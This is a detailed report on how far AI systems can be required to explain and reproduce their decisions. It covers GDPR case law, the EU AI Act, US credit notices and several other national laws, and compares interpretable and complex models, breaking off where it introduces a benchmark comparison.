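# How Far Explainability and Reproducibility Can Be Required of AI Systems

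## What explaining and reproducing an AI system mean, and what they are for

Lawmakers, financial supervisors and scientific journals increasingly ask that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be explainable and reproducible. Explaining a system means telling someone why it gave a particular output, or how it works in general. Reproducing means repeating a run, a training process or an experiment and checking whether the result is the same. A bank that scores loan applications by computer may be asked to do both, because a refused applicant wants a reason and the bank's supervisor wants to see the same file produce the same score. Explainability and reproducibility each cover several different demands, and a method that meets one may not help with the others.

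### Models a person can read and models nobody can

Most current AI systems rely on a model, a mathematical formula that turns an input (a loan application, a photograph, a question) into an output (a score, a label, a text). The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer sets these parameters from examples, so nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. The computer typically starts with arbitrary values, runs examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. For a loan model, the examples are past borrowers, and the right answer is whether each of them repaid. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the examples are texts, and the right answer is the next fragment of text.

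Some models are small enough to print on a page. A lender might score loan applicants with ten rules, such as adding 20 points for five years with the same bank, subtracting 15 for each missed payment in the last two years, and subtracting 10 if debts exceed half of yearly income. It would then approve anyone who reaches 60. The points are the model's parameters, which the lender can set by hand or through training. An applicant can recompute her score by hand, find the rule that put her below 60, and dispute it.

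A neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, has no such line. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. At one operation a second, checking those by hand would take more than 300 years. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters, according to *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). Networks are also hard to explain because the effect of one parameter depends on a great many others, whereas each line of the points table means something by itself.

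Whether a person can follow a model depends on its size as well as its type. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed a strict test under which a person given the input and the parameters should be able to work through every calculation in reasonable time. A long rule list, a deep decision tree or a weighted sum over thousands of inputs fails that test, and Lipton argued that any of them could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes. A requirement that allowed decision trees and banned neural networks would therefore permit some models that nobody can follow.

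Publishing the parameters does not help either. Gilpin and colleagues point out that a list of every parameter and operation is a complete explanation of a network, but hardly anyone could understand it. They consider an explanation more complete when it lets a person predict the network's behavior in more situations, and they find that the descriptions people understand most easily often predict little.

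### Who is asking, and about what

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish knowing the reasons for one decision, such as why a lender rejected a particular application, from knowing the patterns a system follows in general. They call the first "local" and the second "global", though "single-decision" and "whole-system" explanation are plainer names. They hypothesized that people who need a justification want single-decision explanations, while people looking for bias or doing science want whole-system ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues divide the audience in much the same way, with customers in one group and developers, validators and regulators in the other.

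People who ask for explanations also differ in what they know and how much time they have. A doctor at a bedside must take in an explanation quickly, while someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the two international standards bodies, gives different goals for different parties. Developers want to find and fix faults, users want to know how far to rely on a system, and the firms that offer it want to show that they comply with the law. The specification also covers auditors and the people a system makes decisions about.

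A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification also distinguishes a rationale from a justification, a distinction many requirements miss. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification gives enough information to choose that decision, whether or not that information played any part in it. Suppose a lender writes to an applicant that her debts are too high. Her debts may be high enough to warrant refusal, even though the model's score fell mainly because of her postcode. The letter would then be a sound justification but a false rationale, and she could not tell from it whether her debts had caused the refusal. The same doubt applies to human decision-makers. Lipton observes that people readily explain their actions, though their explanations seem unlikely to reveal how their brains arrived at those actions.

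### A vocabulary without agreement

Official bodies use "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting senses. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability concerns why a model gave an output and interpretability concerns how it got there. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reverses the two in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, where explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". ISO/IEC concedes that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency" and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for both. Researchers' usage is also inconsistent. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, and Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still call interpretability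 an ill-defined concept.

If a contract demands "an interpretable system" without defining the term, the supplier can choose between giving reasons and describing how the system works. A better contract states the question to be answered, who may ask it and what the answer is for. Each term below has one meaning throughout the rest of this report.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Explanation | An answer, given to a particular person for a particular purpose, to why a system produced an output or how it works |
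| Interpretable model | A model whose full calculation a person can read and follow, such as a short points table |
| Complex model | A model whose calculation is too large or too entangled for a person to follow, such as a neural network |
| After-the-fact explanation | An explanation that a separate method computes once a complex model has given its output (often called post hoc) |
| Feature attribution | An after-the-fact explanation that gives each input a share of the output; SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods |
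| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of which change in the inputs would have changed the decision |
| Faithfulness | The degree to which an explanation matches what the model in fact computed |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text a language model writes before its answer |
| Provider | The party that develops an AI system |
| Deployer | The party that uses an AI system on others |

### Rerun, retraining and replication

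Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) suggests in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) that firms document the repeatability of a model's results where they cannot practicably explain them. Repeatability is not equivalent to explainability, as the Commission notes, since a system can consistently refuse the same person for a bad reason.

"Reproducible" is, if anything, the looser word. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorts 101 papers published since 2017 into eight topics. Under 30% of the papers were mainly about regenerating the original result from the original code and data. The largest topic, at 19.8%, was how to choose between competing models. Definitions also contradict one another. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) cites one author who uses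 "replication" to mean regenerating published results from the original code and data, and others who use it to mean confirming a finding with independent investigators, data and methods.

For AI systems it is clearer to ask what someone repeats:

- A rerun gives the same stored model the same input again, to see whether the output is the same. No training takes place.
- Retraining repeats the training from the same data and code, to see whether the same model results.
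- Replication means that an independent team obtains the same finding, whether or not it uses the same code and data.

PDPC's "repeatability" means making the same decision in the same scenario, which is close to a rerun. Its "reproducibility" means that an independent verification team gets the same results with the same AI method from the firm's documentation, which could involve any of the three. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, instead uses categories based on who does the work and whose materials they use. These categories fit commercial language models badly. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) tried to repeat studies that relied on such models and found that the attempts matched neither ACM's definition of reproducibility nor its definition of replicability,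 partly because the models change. A true rerun requires the stored model, and the provider of a commercial service usually holds the only copy.

Whoever writes a reproducibility test must also state how closely the two results have to match, because ACM's definitions require agreement "with stated precision". The strictest standard is bitwise identity, which means the results are equal in every stored digit. A looser standard requires only the same decision. If a lender approves scores of 0.65 and above, a score of 0.61274 on Monday and one of 0.61279 on Tuesday both lead to refusal. The loosest standard is statistical and requires error rates or approval rates over many cases to agree within a stated margin, although some individuals may move from refusal to approval. Such changes can happen after retraining even when the new model is exactly as accurate as the old one. Researchers use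 the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of several models that are equally accurate overall but decide individual cases differently.

Gundersen grades scientific experiments on a similar scale. A repeat may produce the same outcome, produce a different outcome that supports the same analysis, or agree with the original only in its conclusion. Theorists have found the strict end of this scale hard to reach. A formal definition from 2022 requires a learning algorithm to give the same result when it trains on fresh samples from the same population, for most settings of its random choices. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) calls this "highly restrictive" and proposes weaker versions, one of which requires the same output on most points instead of all.

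### What a requirement can be for

Some AI systems don't need explaining, either because their errors do little harm or because long testing has earned trust. Doshi-Velez and Kim give sorting mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They argue that explanation is needed when nobody has fully specified what the system should achieve, because a good test score then doesn't measure everything that matters. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The rating matched the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to decide who should get urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept them alive.

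A requirement to explain or reproduce may serve at least six purposes:

- Contesting a decision. Lipton sets two conditions for an explanation that supports a challenge: it must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are.
- Correcting data. The affected person needs to see the values that the system held about her, which an account of the model's reasoning may never mention.
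- Finding discrimination. This takes many decisions, and sometimes no explanation at all. PDPC describes a hiring-software firm, pymetrics, that applies the American "four-fifths rule": if a model selects 50 of 100 male applicants, it must select at least 40 of 100 women. Counting outcomes is enough to run that test, though not to find the cause of a failure.
- Supervising a firm. A financial supervisor wants to know whether the whole model is sound and whether the firm's own staff understand it. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, objected to "black box" credit ratings on the second ground, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recall.
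- Investigating an accident. The investigator needs a record of what went in and what came out. PDPC gives the example of a recorder in a self-driving car that logs the vehicle's position and the moments when the system takes control or suffers a fault.
- Trusting a research result. Here replication carries the most weight. Gundersen argues that repeating an experiment strengthens belief in that experiment's result, while only new and different experiments add evidence for the hypothesis behind it.

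These purposes can conflict even in a single loan refusal. Suppose a bank uses a complex model and refuses a woman a loan. It sends her a counterfactual explanation, of the kind PDPC recommends, that it would have approved her if her average debt had been 15% lower. This is useful if she wants to apply again next year, because she can start paying off what she owes.

Suppose the bank's file on the applicant includes a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The explanation is still faithful, since the debt figure did affect the model's output. But it doesn't give the amount, so she can't notice the error, and she may spend a year reducing her debts to make up for a loan she never took out. A printout of her file would have helped her more, even if it didn't mention the model. If she instead suspects that the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances, neither document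 would help her check. That requires the bank's decisions on thousands of other people, which a regulator has a legitimate reason to see but she does not.

What counts as reproducing a system likewise depends on the purpose. An ombudsman who orders a rerun and gets a bitwise identical score has good evidence that the bank has handed over the model and file it used. But the file still contains the stranger's debt, so the rerun returns the same wrong refusal. Suppose the bank then retrains the model, and the new version is equally accurate across all customers but approves the applicant on the uncorrected file. The retraining satisfies the bank's supervisor, who asked for statistically the same performance, although it fails the standard of the same decision. The applicant has learned that her refusal depended partly on which of two equally good models the bank happened to be using.

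A rule that requires the bank to provide "an explanation" or "reproducible results" does not specify which of these the bank must provide. Anyone who writes or must comply with such a rule needs to know exactly what it requires, for whom and to what standard; whether any existing method can meet that requirement; and what meeting it would cost.

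## Reading what the law already requires

The fullest judicial account of what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). It arose from a dispute over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. She asked the firm how it had arrived at the rating, and the case eventually reached the EU's highest court. The judgment is now the starting point for anyone who makes fully automated decisions about people in the EU.

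### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is a contract or consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the outcome. Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the personal data, must provide it. The controller can be the scoring firm as well as the company that turns the customer away. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when its client draws strongly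 on the score.

Scholars had long disagreed about whether these articles create a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed, and Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that Article 15 already provided one.

The Court sided with the second view and found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. The firm had told CK very little. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the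 intervals within which different data are assigned the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead requires the controller to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly enough for her to understand which of her data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough. A firm may therefore use a neural network, but it can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that the model is too complicated or that nobody knows how it works.

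The words "actually applied" matter most for anyone checking compliance. They require a rationale rather than a mere justification, so the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was actually made, though the Court set no test for measuring faithfulness.

In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Court suggests that, for profiling of this kind, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the finding to the national judge, and the explanation must still match what the system did, so paragraph 62 is not a safe harbor, though firms will be tempted to treat it as one.

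A counterfactual explanation can leave errors in a person's file hidden. The Court dealt with these separately, placing the right to check the accuracy of one's data under the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15, which comes with a copy of the data. A well-drafted request asks for both the copy and the explanation. CK was also entitled to the profile the firm had actually sent to the phone company, and to an explanation of why it differed from the one she had seen.

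The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must be detailed enough for its recipient to verify, but the Court of Justice did not require that much detail. If a controller believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that EU law precludes Austria's rule, which generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret, because the interests must be balanced case by case. A judge may therefore be able to check an explanation that its recipient can't.

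Article 12 of the GDPR gives the controller one month to answer, plus two more months if requests are complex or numerous, and the answer is normally free. The right has a large gap because the judgment concerns solely automated decisions. A bank whose loan officers seriously weigh each score before deciding can therefore argue that it owes no explanation of this kind.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

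The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills that gap. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists such systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, decide on school admissions or determine access to public benefits. The list is based on use, so it covers a large language model that ranks job applicants, and it would also cover a points table used for the same purpose if the table counts as AI. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, with a code of practice to help them comply.

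Most of the explanations the Act requires are given by companies to authorities. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling it. This must include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimize, and dated and signed test reports. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to authorities on request, but an applicant has no right to see it.

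Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any technical ability to provide information that helps explain that output. A provider can read "where applicable" as requiring a description of any explanation tools the system has, without obliging the provider to build them. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override it or stop the system.

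Article 86 gives affected people the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (except those for critical infrastructure), and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so a loan officer's involvement no longer rules out an explanation. But a description of the system's role could be much less detailed than the explanation of procedure and principles that the Court required from Dun & Bradstreet. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right, so a fully automated refusal stays under the GDPR.

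The record-keeping duties are fairly loose. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The article lists what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where the log must show at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. A credit-scoring provider must decide for itself whether "appropriate" logging includes every applicant's input. Articles 19 and 26 then require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An applicant who complains in the eighth month may find that the log of her refusal is gone, although banks must keep theirs as part of the records that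 financial law requires.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the AI Omnibus), entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a lender that buys a scoring system in November 2027 may not face the duties for years.

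It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a German law firm's guide, places the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it is postponed too, and without it Article 86 arguably has nothing to apply to. A deployer that wants to avoid being the test case can answer requests for explanation now with little effort, since the article requires only a description of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

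### The unfinished change to Article 22

The AI Omnibus is one half of a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The other half would amend the GDPR, including Article 22, and is not law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission's wording would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Member states also resisted. An explanatory note to a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its exceptions but clarifies that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would remove banks' doubt about whether automated scoring qualifies, since a loan officer can always do the same work by hand. Loan applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

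A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also deals with abuse of access requests, on which the right to an explanation depends. One example of abuse is making a request in the hope of a refusal, in order to claim compensation. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament had not yet adopted one when Rijo (2026) reported on the talks a few days later in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. A compliance officer should therefore work from the existing Article 22 and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

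### American credit notices

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply to every refusal, whether a person or a computer made it. The lender must notify a consumer within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the reasons or tell her that she may ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender must answer within 30 days of her request.

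The reasons must be specific and principal. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the regulation's commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. An Austrian customer can demand a fuller explanation, but these reasons reach many people who would never have requested one.

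The commentary describes how to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

An applicant who has been with her bank for two years, recently missed one payment and has high debts gets 0, −15 and −10 points under three rules from the points table in the previous section. The averages below are invented.

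| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with bank | 0 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −3 | 12 | −4 | 11 |
| High debts | −10 | −4 | 6 | −5 | 5 |

Her short time with the bank is the main reason if she is compared with people who just passed, but the missed payment is the main reason if she is compared with all applicants. The commentary allows both methods, so there is no single legally correct main reason, even for a model that fits on a page. A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to divide the score among the factors before it can make either comparison.

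In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders still have to give such reasons, because the circular interpreted the Act and Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for models that are hard to explain. The commentary's requirement of accuracy also remains. The withdrawal left lenders without a clear statement of how their regulator read the rule, and may have reduced their fear of enforcement by the Bureau. Applicants can still sue for actual losses and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

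Regulation B also requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. It is one of the few rules here that reliably preserves the input, although it doesn't require the lender to keep the model. In their guidance on model risk, supervisors ask banks for more documentation than this.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

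The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. A tool meets this test if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if a human makes the final decision. The law can cover a language model that ranks people for a human reviewer, but not one that only summarizes their files. It also excludes chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for such decisions, provided that their terms of use prohibit using them this way.

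After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. In the notice, the deployer must also explain how to get further details, including the tool's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can ask to correct wrong data, though not a score or prediction, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

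The notice need not contain the reasons for the decision. The repealed law required a statement of the principal reasons, including how and to what extent the system contributed. Under the new law, the human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the applicant has no equivalent right. Even the reviewer is not entitled to source code or model weights. A deployer may withhold trade secrets from the applicant as long as it tells her it is doing so. Credit is a partial exception in practice because federal law still requires lenders to give reasons. A federal notice can also satisfy Colorado's requirements if it contains what both laws require. The state attorney general must adopt rules on the content of notices by 1 January 2027, which could require more detail about data and the tool's role.

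Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. The law mentions version identifiers and changelogs, which would show that version 2.3 of a tool handled an application, but not what that version would do with the same application today. *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, explains that only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation first.

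### California, the United Kingdom, South Korea and France

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such tools for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. If a person asks, the business must explain the tool's logic in enough detail for her to understand how the tool processed her information to produce its output, and must tell her how the business used that output. The regulations exempt trade secrets and much of the personal data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law, so Regulation B matters more to a refused borrower. Separate state rules on employment discrimination require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for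 four years.

The United Kingdom has loosened the European model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and now generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits where sensitive data are used. The person affected must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 15 still gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, in the same words that the Court of Justice interpreted in CK's case. British courts may consider that ruling but don't have to follow it.

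South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision since March 2024. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as this is technically feasible. The Court of Justice refused to accept technical infeasibility as an excuse, so a company that could truthfully report that no method explains its neural network well would have an argument under the AI Basic Act that it would not have in the EU.

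French law requires the most detailed explanations, though only for decisions by public bodies. Since 2017, a person subject to an administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask for the data processed, the parameters and, where applicable, their weighting in her case, and the operations carried out. An agency can provide this for a points table but would struggle to do so intelligibly for a neural network. In 2018, the Constitutional Council added that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

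### How far the duties reach

Apart from the French rule, none of these laws gives an affected person anything close to a full technical account, and the Court of Justice treated such an account as a poor explanation. Authorities can get more detail. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can demand a high-risk system's source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and tests and documentation have proved insufficient.

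None of the laws covered here requires a firm to show that rerunning a system gives the same output. The closest requirement is Article 15 of the AI Act, under which high-risk systems must perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. That is a statistical standard for the system as a whole, so individual decisions can still change.

A firm may still need to rerun its model to defend itself. The GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply, and a judge who doubts an explanation can order the firm to hand over the evidence behind it. In CK's case, the disclosed score contradicted the one that led to her being refused. A firm in that position could rerun the model to find out which score was right if it had kept the input and the exact model version. If it had kept only a changelog, the court would have to rely on the firm's word.

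| Rule | Explanation owed to the affected person | Records | Rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | On request, normally within a month: procedure and principles actually applied | No fixed log; the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance | No duty; useful as evidence |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028) | On request under Article 86: role of the system and main elements of the decision | Technical file for 10 years; logs for at least 6 months | No duty; consistent performance overall |
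| US Regulation B | Specific principal reasons, in the notice or on request | Application, information used and reasons for 25 months | No duty |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Within 30 days: the decision and the tool's role, without the reasons | At least 3 years, including version identifiers | No duty |
| California privacy rules (compliance by January 2027) | On request: the tool's logic and how the business used its output | 4 years for employers' decision data, under separate rules | No duty |
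| United Kingdom | Information about the decision; the logic involved on request | No fixed log | No duty |
| South Korea | On request for fully automated decisions; for high-impact AI, main criteria where technically feasible | Documentation of safety measures for high-impact AI | No duty |
| France (public bodies) | On request: data, parameters, any weights applied and operations | Enough to answer the request | No duty |

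## Choosing a model simple enough to read

None of the laws in the previous section bans complex models outright. A stricter rule would allow only interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people, such as those about loans, bail or medical treatment. Nobody would then need a separate method to explain the decision. Whether that rule is reasonable depends mostly on how much it would reduce accuracy.

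### Points, rules and curves

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 100 points, subtracts 30 for high debt and 25 for a missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant with both problems scores 100 − 30 − 25 = 45, so the lender refuses her. This calculation is the reason for the refusal. She can see that her debts lost her more points than the missed payment, and that she would have passed with either problem alone, scoring 70 or 75. If the missed payment was recorded in error, she knows that correcting it will get her the loan.

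She can't tell from the table why high debt lowers the score by 30 points rather than 20, because that depends on the lender's data about past borrowers. She may also be unable to check the inputs. If one line subtracts 20 points for a poor rating from a data supplier, and the supplier computes that rating with a neural network, she can read only part of the model. A rule that requires interpretable models should therefore cover the inputs as well as the final formula.

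People have written such tables by hand since at least 1928, when a parole table gave points for being a "ne'er do well", as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) recounts in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A computer can also choose the rules or points from data, by searching for the model that minimizes

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules,

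where λ is the price of each extra rule. With λ = 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. RiskSLIM, a program for points tables, uses a smoother measure of error and allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10. One of its tables predicts arrest within three years of release from a person's age and prior arrests. A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 4 means 95.3%.

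A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. A rule list is even simpler, because the first rule that fits a person decides the case. Rudin gives an example that a program called CORELS produced from Florida court data. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Any reader can see that this list flags every 18-year-old man, even one with no record, so such a man can object to the rule itself but has no error in his file to correct.

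Short trees and rule lists also have abrupt cutoffs. If a tree splits at debts of half a year's income, one euro of extra debt can reverse an applicant's result. Older training methods, which add one question at a time, can produce 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Newer programs search for the best small tree, but Billa et al. found that models designed to stay this sparse take significantly longer to train.

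Additive models replace each line of the points table with a curve:

score = starting value + f₁(debt) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years with the bank).

Each f is a curve that the lender can print. The applicant finds her debt on the horizontal axis, reads off its contribution, does the same for the other inputs and adds up the results. If the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, a fixed formula then converts the sum into a probability. A curve can show that debt is harmless up to a third of income and gets steadily worse after that, which a single deduction of 30 points can't show. It can also expose a mistake, as in the pneumonia model described earlier, where a doctor would have seen asthma lowering the predicted risk of death.

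But a curve doesn't show what would happen if someone changed her behavior. If people with high debts also tend to miss payments, training can assign much of the combined effect to either curve with little change in accuracy. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes an additive model built from readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or sampling quirks, and that users should not treat them as causal thresholds without checking them against expert knowledge.

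The best-known boosted version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds its curves from many tiny decision trees, each of which looks at one input and corrects some of the error left by the others. The trees for each input add up to a single stepped curve, so nobody has to read the trees themselves. An EBM can also include surfaces for pairs of inputs, so that the same debt counts for more when income is low. These surfaces are harder to read, and Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds that they are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or compare with what experts know. Koike limited each surface to a simple hill shape and still matched the accuracy of standard additive models on six benchmarks. A rule-writer could ask for similar limits, for instance that the score never rises as debt rises.

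### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions rarely need a complex model. The claim is strongest for tabular data, where each column means something on its own, such as age or debt. When such data is well prepared, she writes, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no significantly better than simple models. She bases this partly on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and trying again, which a complex model would have made harder.

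She also offers a theoretical reason based on model multiplicity. She conjectures that a large and varied set of about equally accurate models probably includes a simple one. This doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists for a particular dataset, or that anyone will find it.

Complexity can itself cause errors. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 factors for each person. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. According to Rudin, the three-rule list above has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, though she gives no figures.

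That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. Rudin concedes that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. The result shows that courts gained little from 130 factors, but not that three rules can match a neural network. Her credit example is a better test. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and explain it. An additive model won one of the prizes, and interpretable models predicted default as well as the black boxes.

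Financial regulators give more weight to the possible loss of accuracy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that complex models that perform better could help banks manage risk and serve customers, and that overly strict demands for explanation could block useful innovation. Accuracy also matters to applicants, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid. But the argument holds only where the complex model is more accurate.

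### How large the gap is

*TabArena* (2025) compared simple and complex models on 51 tabular datasets, splitting each into training and test data the same way for every method. For most yes-or-no outcomes, it measured performance by AUC. For loan defaults, AUC is the probability that the model rates a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the table below, the additive model is an EBM, and the linear model gives each input a single weight. Both are tuned, but neither blends several configurations, which would make them harder to read.

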